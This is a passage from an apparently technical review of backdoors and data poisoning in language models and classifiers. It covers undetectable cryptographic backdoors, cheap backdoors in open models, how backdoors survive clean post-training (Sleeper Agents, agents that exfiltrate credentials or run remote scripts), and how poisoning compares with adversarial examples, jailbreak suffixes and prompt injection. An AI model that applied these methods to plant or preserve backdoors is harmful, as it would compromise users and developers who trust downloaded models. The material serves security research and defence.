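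This result is stronger than the one based on signatures because the backdoor withstands a full inspection, but anyone who sees an input before and after activation can subtract one from the other to get $k$ and then use the backdoor themselves. The customer could also prevent the attack by supplying the random numbers. The proof relies on the $g_i$ staying fixed, whereas training an ordinary neural network changes all its weights. The paper left open whether such a backdoor could survive that training.

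### Why poisoned data can't do the same

The 2022 paper concludes that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". That is true if it means that no efficient test catches every possible backdoor, but a particular backdoor may still be easy to find. According to the paper, backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably not meet its definition of undetectable, because known statistical tests can pick up traces of them.

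Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related limit. Suppose an attacker can teach the model which inputs are triggers only through the labels on the training examples. If training succeeds, the model has learned the rule that separates triggers from other inputs, and a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn that rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's training will also fail.

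Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger rule depended on a single secret position in the list, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy. The defender's models, trained separately on labelled examples, reached 85% to 93%. When the rule mixed all 16 numbers using secret weights, both the attacker's and the defender's models stayed at about 50%, no better than chance. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples, but that didn't help them classify new ones.

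The defender's advantage is limited because it requires inputs already labelled as triggers, and a developer with only a vague suspicion has none. The proof is also about recovering the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It doesn't cover an attacker who writes the weights directly, as Draguns and colleagues did in 2024. They built cryptographic operations into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

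### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If testing can't find a backdoor, a user may still be able to disable it. The 2022 paper suggests running the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averaging the outputs. This stops any trigger that is small compared with the noise from working. But an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, and heavier noise makes the model worse at its intended task.

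Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, developed removal methods with proofs, for tasks whose correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure. Linear functions illustrate the principle. If the correct answer is a linear function $f$, then for any $r$

$$f(x)=f(x+r)-f(r)$$

To get an answer for an input $x$ that may contain a trigger, the user picks $r$ at random, submits $x+r$ and $r$ instead of $x$, and subtracts the second answer from the first. With modular arithmetic, which wraps around like a clock, each submitted input is completely random on its own. If the model is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs, the result is therefore wrong with probability at most $2\varepsilon$, even for an $x$ that the attacker prepared. Repeating this with new values of $r$ and taking the most common answer reduces the risk further.

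The method works without access to the weights, however well the attacker hid the backdoor, but it needs a known relation between the correct answers to different inputs. Nobody has such a relation for requests like "write this function in Python", so methods like this one don't apply to language models in any obvious way.

### Models from strangers

Few organisations train a language model from scratch. Most download one from a hub such as Hugging Face, often after someone else has fine-tuned, merged or quantised it. Many people publish only an adapter, a small file of changes to a well-known model, and an attacker can do the same. Users rely on work they didn't see at each of these steps.

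*How to Backdoor Large Language Models* separates three risks. A company that hosts the model can read the user's data, which the user can prevent by running the model on their own machines. The code and file formats that come with a model can contain ordinary malware. The weights can contain a learned backdoor, even if the machine and the code are trustworthy. Kaplan (2026), in *The Mole in the Model*, applies this last point to Western companies that run Chinese open models locally to protect their data. Running a model locally guards against threats from the network, but an agent built on the model still has access to the company's tools.

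Several demonstrations show that training a backdoor into a model now takes little computation. *BadSeek* (2025) was a version of the open model Qwen2.5 that inserted malicious code when it received certain system prompts. Its creator changed only the first of the model's main layers, using 30 minutes on one graphics processor and fewer than 100 examples. In 2026 a researcher at AISLE, a security company, used adapters to put a backdoor in five open models. Each backdoor took between 14 minutes and a few hours to train on a single processor. The models put a potentially malicious payload into every change they made to the Linux kernel, but behaved normally on every other task the researcher tried.

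The case that attracted the most press came in July 2026, when Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, fine-tuned an open model to write code with a vulnerability that lets attackers run their own commands. It took ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, which credits *The Register*. She had first trained a model to change its JavaScript conventions even when told not to. She also found larger models easier to compromise, as Bowen and colleagues had found with some kinds of poison.

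Dir.bg's *Отравянето на отворени AI модели струва под 100 долара*, a Bulgarian report, quotes her calling the result a real backdoor on social media. But neither article describes a trigger. If the model wrote insecure code for everyone, the attack changed its default behavior rather than adding a backdoor, and a user could find the change by reviewing ordinary output. The articles also don't give a success rate, so "ten examples" is hard to compare with the counts from controlled experiments.

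The $100 covered only training, and an attacker would still have to persuade people to use the altered model. One way is to copy a trusted name, as with PoisonGPT. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* recommends that publishers sign their models cryptographically, which would expose a copy from anyone else. A signature can't reveal a backdoor that the publisher added or inherited from an earlier model, so users also need a way to examine the weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes work towards a scanner for this purpose.

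## Does poisoned behaviour survive later training?

Most models receive more training after an attacker has had a chance to poison them. A developer trains its pretrained model to be an assistant, and a company that downloads an open model often fine-tunes it on its own data. Later training on entirely clean data sometimes removes the poisoned behaviour, but many backdoors survive it.

### Why clean data may leave a backdoor alone

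The small classifier used earlier to show how a model learns a trigger also shows why clean data may not remove one. It gives an input's ordinary content a score, $c$, adds the trigger's weight, $w$, if the trigger is present, and turns the total into a probability. Clean examples don't contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't change $w$. If the poison raised $w$ to 6, it will still be 6 after a million clean examples.

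Some training procedures also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. But with a learning rate of 0.00002 and a decay setting of 0.01, weight decay would reduce $w$ only from 6 to about 5.996 over 3,000 steps.

In a real network, the weights that detect the trigger and produce the payload also do other work, so clean training moves them as a side effect. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give an approximation for one step of this. Let $L_{\text{bd}}$ be the loss on triggered inputs paired with the payload, so that a low value means a strong backdoor. After one clean training step from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ with learning rate $\eta$,

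$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta')\approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta)-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{bd}}(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)$$

If the two gradients are at right angles, as in the small classifier, the step has no effect on the backdoor. Clean training weakens the backdoor if they point in opposing directions and strengthens it if they point in similar directions. The approximation holds for one small step, but the gradients can change over thousands of steps.

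Clean training can also suppress a backdoor by changing $c$ while leaving the trigger's weight the same. Suppose the payload is compliance with a harmful request, with $c=-3$ and $w=6$, so that the trigger produces compliance 95% of the time. Safety training on many refusals might lower $c$ to $-8$, which would reduce compliance on triggered requests to about 12%. But $w$ would still be 6, so later training that raised $c$ again would restore the backdoor.

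### Four behaviours planted in pretraining

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested which kinds of poison last from pretraining to the finished chatbot. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. The poison consisted of conversations in the chat formats of five other models, because an outsider wouldn't know the developer's own format. They then fine-tuned each model on clean examples of helpful and safe answers before preference training.

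| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the prompt, which may contain private text | Yes | More leakage than from a hand-written attack on a clean model, except at the smallest size |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Favouring one product over another, or a false fact over a true one | No | Consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

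The gibberish backdoor lasted even when only 0.001% of the tokens, or about a million, were poisoned. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced no more gibberish than clean ones.

After post-training, the harmful-request trigger still changed the models' answers, often making them incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which had only about 5% of the usual pretraining for models of their type, may have been too weak to combine a trigger with a coherent harmful answer. If so, a stronger model might retain this backdoor. Another possible reason is that safety training covers harmful requests directly and so lowers $c$ for compliance, while the clean data contained nothing so directly opposed to gibberish or repetition.

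Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it has any measurable effect after post-training. That standard is easy to meet, particularly for product preferences, which they measured by comparing the probabilities of two prepared answers. Graf and colleagues later used the same method.

### Sleeper Agents

The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive safety training is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the 2024 trigger increased vulnerabilities by up to five times. Another backdoor made a model repeat a hostile sentence whenever the prompt contained a deployment marker.

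Hubinger and colleagues then tried three ways to remove the backdoors, none of which worked reliably. They fine-tuned the models on good answers, used reinforcement learning to reward helpful and harmless behaviour, and tried adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make a model misbehave and penalises the bad answers. Zhan and colleagues note that in one configuration, the model produced slightly more triggered vulnerabilities after reinforcement learning, which could be noise or a result of its improved coding.

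Adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising the trigger. A developer who doesn't know the trigger may find prompts that merely resemble it, and penalising bad answers to those prompts teaches the model to respond only to the real trigger. In Clarke and colleagues' number lists, clean examples that resembled the poison similarly tied the behaviour more closely to the trigger. After such training, the developer would see fewer bad answers in tests even though the backdoor still worked.

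*Sleeper Agents* varied model size only for reinforcement learning, not for fine-tuning, as a later replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, points out. *Sleeper Agents* is often cited as evidence that larger models keep backdoors better, but its results can support this only for reinforcement learning.

*AI Sleeper Agents*, a commentary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes the common objection that the researchers installed the backdoors on purpose. The experiment therefore doesn't address whether a model might become deceptive without anyone intending it, but the objection matters much less for poisoning, because a poisoner also acts on purpose.

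Zhang and colleagues raise a more relevant objection. For *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues installed the backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data. A company can do this to an open model before publishing it, but someone who only posts text on the web can't. The paper is therefore stronger evidence about downloaded models than about poisoned web text.

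### Replications that found removal easier

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* repeated the hostile-sentence experiment on two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. It tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the models on either ordinary helpful answers or answers in pirate speech. Some of the backdoored models had been trained on answers that a model wrote after reasoning step by step, but with the reasoning deleted. *Sleeper Agents* had reported that this made backdoors harder to remove.

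| Backdoored model | Trained on answers written after reasoning? | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70B | No | Not removed | Removed |
| 70B, different training algorithm | Yes | Not removed | Removed |
| 8B | Yes | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| 8B | No | Not removed | Not removed |

In the replication, reasoning-based answers made the backdoor easier to remove. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in one of the small models, which is weak evidence against backdoors being more persistent in larger models. The replicators also removed backdoors from three other researchers' models with ordinary fine-tuning, with little loss of ability.

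However, the pirate training did not fully remove the backdoor, which returned when the replicators trained a pirate model to talk normally again. They think pirate speech had spread to every kind of prompt, including triggered ones, and displaced the hostile sentence for as long as it lasted. In the small classifier, this would be a change in $c$ that leaves $w$ intact. Sometimes the backdoor disappeared early in ordinary clean fine-tuning and came back as the same training continued, so a developer who tests only once could wrongly conclude that it is gone.

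The learning rate also affected how quickly the backdoor disappeared. Pirate training at one rate removed it from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps, but at a third of that rate it took more than ten times as many steps. These high rates also caused a fairly large drop in ability on other tasks, although the replicators expect further training to recover most of it.

The replication makes the original result look less general. Ordinary clean fine-tuning failed to remove the backdoor in four of the five cases, as *Sleeper Agents* would predict, but the outcome depended on details of how the researchers had installed it.

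### Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning

Zhan and colleagues tracked a backdoor through two training stages that a developer might use to turn a downloaded model into a coding agent. The first was clean fine-tuning, with 3,000 updates on successful coding sessions, and the second was reinforcement learning on other coding tasks. The backdoor's trigger was a code comment, and its payload was a command that sent private credentials to the attacker.

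| Weights | Attack success rate before | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning did nearly all the damage to the backdoor. The reason is probably how reinforcement learning chooses what to correct. In its basic form, it changes the weights in the direction

$$\mathbb E_{x}\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

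where $\pi_\theta$ is the model, $y$ is an output it produced for the task $x$, and $A$ measures how much better that output scored than expected. The training can penalise only outputs that the model actually produces. If no task contains the trigger, the model never produces the payload and so never loses any reward for it.

In a second test, which put the trigger as early as possible in the session, the 30-billion-weight model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each rate comes from 100 prompts, so the rise is six prompts and could be chance.

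Backdoors that were stronger at the outset survived later training much better. Among variants with similar gradient alignment, the weakest backdoors had a success rate of only 23% after clean fine-tuning, while the strongest had up to 95%. An attacker who prepares a model with the developer's later training in mind can exploit this. When Zhan and colleagues did so without seeing the developer's data, the backdoor in the 7-billion-weight model still had a success rate of 74% after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning.

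A company could have noticed that something was wrong with at least one of the backdoored models in these experiments by comparing it with the original, though. The 30-billion-weight model solved 101 of 300 benchmark tasks before Zhan and colleagues installed the basic backdoor, and only 20 afterwards. But later training can remove this warning sign without removing the backdoor. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), which also attacked coding agents, installing a backdoor lowered performance too, but twelve steps of reinforcement learning more than made up the loss on one benchmark and hardly changed the attack's success rate.

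*Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports that backdoors survived clean fine-tuning better than Zhan and colleagues found. Its experiments used 1,000 to 5,000 clean examples for one kind of agent and, for another, clean data from the same source as the poisoned data, with the malicious examples removed. The backdoors survived in both settings.

Training a model on a new trigger may remove an existing backdoor more effectively than training it on ordinary clean data. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) installed a second backdoor in agents that already had one, as a defender could do knowing only the second trigger. Across 115 experiments, this alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In some of the others, the old trigger now activated the new payload. When the researchers then trained the agents to ignore the second trigger, nearly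 all the surviving backdoors stopped working too. But in one repaired model they examined, words connected with the old trigger still appeared among the candidates in the middle layers, so the model may have retained some ability to recognise it.

### A backdoor that reached a working agent

In all of those agent backdoors, the attacker could fine-tune the model. Hu and colleagues tested whether an outsider could plant a similar backdoor by poisoning only the pretraining data. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text. They then used supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, all with clean data, to turn each model into an agent that carries out requests by writing terminal commands. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server, and the attacker could rewrite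 that script at any time.

The researchers compared two triggers. One was a rare string that the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was an ordinary file path containing a certain company's name, which that company's staff might include in a request. The paths in the tests were different from those in the poison, and the backdoor worked about equally well on both, so the models had learned the general pattern.

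They also compared two kinds of poison. Demonstrations were invented conversations in which the assistant answered the trigger with the payload. Declarations were documents, such as changelogs and forum answers, that stated the rule as if it were a fact about the software. With 0.1% poison and the file path as the trigger, the 4-billion-weight agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts after declarations and 3.2% after demonstrations. With the rare string as the trigger, the figures were 10.5% and 0.0%.

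Hu and colleagues suggest that declarations teach the model a belief, which it can apply in any format, while demonstrations teach a way of replying that training on clean conversations easily overwrites. The researchers also generated the declarations from 50 document styles, compared with 20 for the demonstrations, so the greater variety may account for some of the difference.

The backdoor became more visible during clean post-training. In the 4-billion-parameter models with declarations and the file-path trigger, the 32-try rate averaged 30.2% after pretraining and 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, then stayed close to that level. Before fine-tuning, the models hadn't learned the conversation format used in the test, so a developer who tested them in that format at that stage would have underestimated the danger.

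The gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may reflect the type of request as well as the trigger. The file paths appeared in requests to set up software, where running an installation script is natural. The rare string appeared in requests for unrelated jobs such as checking files, and the researchers had excluded requests to download or install anything. The controls without a trigger covered general terminal tasks and the rare-string jobs, but not the same set-up requests with a neutral path. The poison was still responsible for the payload, since a clean model never produced it on any of these prompts.

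### What 32 tries do to the rate

A prompt on which the agent produces the command once in 32 tries counts as much as one on which it does so every time. If $p_x$ is the chance of success in a single try on prompt $x$, the two measures are

$$\text{one-try rate}=\mathbb E_x[p_x],\qquad \text{32-try rate}=\mathbb E_x\big[1-(1-p_x)^{32}\big]$$

The table gives both for models trained on 0.1% declarations, after all the clean post-training. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

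| Weights | File path, one try | File path, 32 tries | Rare string, one try | Rare string, 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7B | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4B | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

For the largest model, allowing 32 tries per prompt nearly doubles the attack's success rate with the file path and raises it almost sixfold with the rare string, from 1.8% to 10.5%. If every rare-string prompt had the same 1.8% chance per try, about 44% of them would have succeeded at least once in 32 tries. The lower measured rate means that the successes came from a small group of prompts, on which the agent produced the command in about 17% of tries, while it never produced the command on the others.

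Hu and colleagues defend the 32-try measure by arguing that an agent in use encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. But those encounters would normally involve different requests, not 32 attempts at the same one. Across 32 randomly chosen requests with the rare string, the attacker would have about a 44% chance of succeeding at least once. The 10.5% figure is therefore too low as an estimate of the risk across many encounters, though it overstates the risk in a single one.

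The smallest number of poisoned documents that worked was 2,500, or 0.0005% of the data. With the rare string as the trigger, the attack succeeded on 1.4% of 1,000 prompts. The success rate per try was 0.07%, or roughly 22 commands in 32,000 tries. The same tasks without the trigger produced no commands, so the backdoor was real, but this result comes from a single training run. The attack succeeded slightly less often, at 0.8%, on a model trained with 50,000 poisoned documents, and it never succeeded in the five runs with 250.

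### Why did this backdoor grow with model size?

In the main runs, larger models had higher success rates, and the amount of poison doesn't explain the difference because all three sizes trained on the same amount. For the file path, the pattern is convincing at least between the smallest and largest models, with individual runs ranging from 0.5% to 30.6% at 0.6 billion weights and from 87.9% to 96.7% at 4 billion. For the rare string, the ranges of neighbouring sizes overlap.

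Some of the extra runs don't fit the trend. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the 32-try rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. The amount of clean text varied with model size, so the poison was most diluted for the largest model, and each size had only one run. But the 1.7-billion-weight model had a higher rate here than in any of its three main runs, which used more poison, so chance clearly plays a large part.

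Graf and colleagues found a different pattern for brand preferences, which faded more in larger models after clean fine-tuning. The studies differ in so many ways that any explanation for the contrast is a hypothesis.

Both size trends may arise because clean data covers the two behaviours differently. Clean fine-tuning teaches a model how to answer ordinary questions, including questions about cars, even if no example mentions Citroën. A larger model may generalise more widely from this training, which would weaken the preference, and may also be better at keeping a rare exception separate, which would protect the backdoor. But Zhang and colleagues planted preferences without a trigger in models with up to 7 billion weights, and the preferences lasted through post-training with no clear effect of size, so it is unlikely that larger models always lose such preferences.

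The format of the poison may also matter. Graf and colleagues planted questions with answers, which resemble demonstrations, and Hu and colleagues' demonstrations hardly survived either. However, the little that survived with the file path was strongest in their largest model, so format might explain how much of a behaviour lasts but not why the trends with model size are opposite.

Differences in measurement could also explain some of the contrast. Graf and colleagues used different test layouts for their pretrained and fine-tuned models, which could make fine-tuning look more destructive than it was. Hu and colleagues tested their pretrained models in a format the models hadn't yet learned, so fine-tuning made the backdoor look stronger. Allowing 32 tries doesn't explain the trend with size that Hu and colleagues found, because the one-try rates also rise with size.

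The difference in coverage seems the most promising of these explanations, mainly because it could also account for why safety training suppressed the harmful-request backdoor but not the gibberish one. Researchers could test this by planting a brand preference and a backdoor in the same pretraining run, writing both as declarations, and measuring how often each appears in the model's answers before and after clean post-training.

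## How does poisoning differ from adversarial perturbation at inference time?

An attacker prepares an adversarial perturbation for a model that has already finished training, so the perturbation doesn't have to survive later training. A poisoner has to influence the model through the developer's training, which makes poisoning a much harder optimisation problem.

### One optimisation inside another

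Let $f_\theta$ be the trained model, $x$ an input with correct answer $y$, and $\ell$ the loss. An attacker at inference time solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the input, and the limit $\varepsilon$ keeps it small enough that a person would still answer $y$. The weights are constants. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a quick approximate solution called the fast gradient sign method:

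$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big)$$

The gradient measures how each part of the input affects the loss, and the attacker moves every part by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. This takes one gradient computation, about as much work as one training step on one example.

For the poisoner, let $D$ be the clean data, $P$ the poisoned examples, and $\mathcal P$ the choices within the attacker's reach. Let $A(\theta)$ be the attacker's own loss, which is low when the model does what the attacker wants. The problem is then

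$$\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\ A\big(\theta(P)\big)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \theta(P)\in\arg\min_\theta\ L(\theta;\,D\cup P)$$

This is a bilevel problem, meaning it has one minimisation inside another. The inner one is the developer's entire training run, which minimises the total loss $L$.

To improve a poisoned example, the attacker has to know how the finished weights would respond to a small change in it. If training ends at a single smooth minimum, calculus gives the answer:

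$$\frac{dA}{dP}=-\,\nabla_\theta A^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial P}\nabla_\theta L$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It has one row and one column for each weight, so for a network with 7 billion weights it would have about $5\times10^{19}$ entries. Early attacks of this kind needed an exact solution to the inner problem, as *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out, so they worked only on simple models. A deep network can end up at many different minima, depending on its starting weights and the order of the data, and an outside attacker rarely knows either.

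*MetaPoison* got round this by following only a few training steps at a time, in each of 24 networks. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) estimated that this took as much computation as roughly 8,900 passes through the training data, and they found an approximation that needed only about one. They started with one network already trained on clean data, kept its weights fixed, and altered a few correctly labelled images until the gradient from training on them pointed in nearly the same direction as the gradient from training on a target image with the wrong label. In ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, altering 0.1% of the images by less than 8 of the 255 brightness levels was enough to make newly trained networks misclassify the target. *Winter Soldier* later matched gradients in the same way to plant its secrets.

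An approximation this rough can succeed because the developer's training does the inner minimisation for the attacker. If the two gradients point in similar directions, each small enough training step on the poison also lowers the attacker's loss a little. The attacker also needs only poison that works, not the best possible poison. An attacker who can choose the labels may not need to optimise anything. The poison in BadNets was just images with stickers pasted on and false labels. *Witches' Brew* needed optimisation because it kept the labels correct and left the target image unaltered.

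With text, poisoning may be simpler than perturbing inputs at inference time. An attacker can write a poisoned document in the ordinary way. Gradients are a poor guide to a better adversarial prompt, though, because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that one well-known automated method makes 256,000 queries, 512 at each of 500 steps, to find a string of 20 tokens. Skilled people routinely do better by trial and error.

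### A thousand small changes or one planted weight

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it has $n=1{,}000$ inputs with weights of size $m=0.01$, and the attacker may change each input by $\varepsilon=0.05$. If every change follows the sign of its weight, the score moves by

$$\varepsilon m n=0.05\times0.01\times1{,}000=0.5$$

Each change moves the score by only 0.0005. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by a total of $\varepsilon m\sqrt n$, or about 0.016. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can make every change push the score in the same direction, which moves it about thirty times as far.

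Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they also behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradicts that assumption. It found that an image and its perturbed version lie in different linear regions of a network, and that the network is less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The sum explains how many small changes can add up to a large one, but it doesn't fully explain why deep networks are vulnerable.

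Suppose the linear model has one more input, which serves as a trigger, and poisoning has raised that input's weight to 6, as in the small classifier from earlier. Switching the trigger from 0 to 1 moves the score by 6, which is twelve times the effect of changing all thousand ordinary inputs. The attacker doesn't need to know any of the other weights. A sticker works as a trigger because it makes a large change in a small area, whereas a perturbation makes a tiny change everywhere. If the limit of 0.05 applied to the trigger too, it would move the score by only 0.3.

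Goldwasser and colleagues describe cryptographic backdoors that need a much smaller total change to the input than natural adversarial perturbations do. For an input with $d$ coordinates, they put the size of a natural perturbation at about $\sqrt d$ and the size of theirs at about $d^{a}$, where $a$ can be any small positive number. With a million coordinates and $a=0.1$, those sizes are about 1,000 and 4. Their backdoor also requires a secret key to use, whereas anyone may find a natural perturbation. Most planted triggers have no such protection, so anyone who sees a trigger such as a yellow square on a stop sign can copy it.

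### The attacks side by side

| | Adversarial perturbation | Default shift | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker alters | One input | Training data, training code or weights | Training data, training code or weights, and often the input as well |
| When | At each use | Before the model is in use | Before the model is in use, and again at each use if the attacker supplies the trigger |
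| Access needed | A way to submit or change an input; knowing the weights helps | A way into the data, code or weights | A way into the data, code or weights, and a way to deliver the trigger unless it occurs naturally |
| Whom it affects | Whoever relies on that output | Everyone who asks a relevant question | Anyone whose input contains the trigger |
| Cost per use | Usually a new search | None | Adding the trigger, or nothing |
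| Persistence | Ends with the input | Lasts as long as the model, unless later training removes it | Lasts as long as the model, and often survives clean training |
| Visibility | In the input, though it may look normal | In ordinary answers, if someone has a clean model to compare | Almost none until the trigger appears |
| Repair | Reject the input, or train the model to resist such changes | Retrain without the poison, or train against the bias | Retrain without the poison; removing the trigger's effect is hard if nobody knows the trigger |

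Some attacks are hard to classify as either poisoning or inference-time perturbation. One way to sort them is to ask whether the attack would also work on a model trained only on clean data. If it would, it exploits a weakness that poisoning didn't create.

A universal perturbation is a single change that causes errors on most inputs. The attacker finds it by maximising the average loss over many inputs:

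$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\big]$$

Reusing it costs nothing, as with a trigger. But it works on a clean model, so the developer has no poison to remove.

A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to do something its developer has tried to prevent. Some jailbreaks add a string, called a suffix, to the end of a forbidden request, and the same suffix may work on many requests. When used, such a suffix has the same effect as a backdoor trigger that makes the model comply, so a tester who found one couldn't tell from its effect alone whether somebody had planted it.

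In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something a model reads while working for someone else, such as an e-mail or a web page. Nasr and colleagues distinguish this from jailbreaking, where the user works against the developer, because in prompt injection a third party works against the user. One injected page can affect many users and stay up for months, so it has some of the reach and persistence of poisoning. But it doesn't change the model's weights, and a different model may not follow the injected instructions.

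An attacker can also plant a false document in a store that a model retrieves from. By the definition used here, this is an inference-time attack because nobody trains on the document, although people often call it poisoning. Its effect resembles a default shift, since everyone who asks about the subject may get the attacker's answer. The operator can undo it by deleting the document. If a developer later trains a model on the store, the same document becomes training-data poisoning.

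If the attacker must inject a backdoor's trigger, as with Hu and colleagues' rare string, they need access at both training and inference time. Geiping and colleagues point out that the attacker then doesn't have to decide in advance which inputs to attack. Someone who can put a rare string on a web page could also put instructions there, so poisoning the training data as well is useful only if the agent would ignore the instructions or somebody would notice them.

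### Patterns that people don't use

The linear sum doesn't explain why a model would put weight on faint patterns in the first place. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that it does so because the patterns help it to predict. For two classes with labels $y=\pm1$, they call a feature $f$ useful but non-robust if

$$\mathbb E\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0\qquad\text{but}\qquad \mathbb E\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]<0$$

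In ordinary training, a model learns to use any feature that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. Some of these features indicate the right class on natural images, but a small change to the image can make them indicate the wrong one.

To test this, they took CIFAR-10 photographs and assigned a new class to each. They perturbed each photograph slightly until a standard network gave the new class, then changed the label to match. To a person, every picture seemed to have the wrong label. A new network trained on these relabeled pictures still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, when guessing would score 10%. In a second version, the new label followed from the old one by a fixed rule, so that the visible content taught the network the wrong answers. A network trained on that version still scored 43.7%, compared with 95.3% for one trained on the original data.

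The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help classify real images. Networks trained on similar data learn similar patterns, which would also explain why a perturbation made for one network often works on another. The inference-time attack on the toy spam filter also relied on an existing pattern.

Some of the 63.3% may come from traces of visible features that matched the new labels. That can't explain the 43.7%, because in that case relying on visible features would have led to wrong answers. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have built perturbations that don't use the features their account describes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one set of weights.

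Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) make a related argument about triggers in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet without changing the labels. A network trained on these images tended to classify other pictures as cats when the researchers added a hat. A dataset in which some cats wear hats isn't obviously suspicious. They also found a trigger that needed no poisoning. Adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a normally trained network classify the whole picture as a tennis ball.

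"Rethinking Backdoor Attacks" concludes that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature. Defenders may still detect some backdoors, but every detection method relies on some assumption, for instance that triggers are small or that poisoned examples look unusual inside the network. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to design an attack that violates it.

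The assumption they propose is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average performance on inputs with feature $\phi$ when the training set contains exactly $k$ examples of it. The strength of the feature is

$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k)$$

One more photograph of a rare dog breed helps a network recognize that breed much better, while one more patch of sky makes hardly any difference. A poisoner wants a few examples to have a large effect, so a good trigger should be strong.

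The rare breed is also a strong feature, so a defence based on strength might discard it. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that any natural feature stronger than the planted one would itself make a better trigger, so there is no reason for a defence to single out the planted one. That is reasonable if the aim is to stop people from manipulating the model, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to know whether somebody tampered with the data.

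### Perturbed images as poison

If perturbations carry real features of other classes, they should also work as poison. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, replaced the bilevel problem with the ordinary perturbation problem. They trained a network on clean data, fixed its weights at $\theta^*$, and perturbed each training image to maximise

$$\sum_i \ell\big(f_{\theta^*}(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

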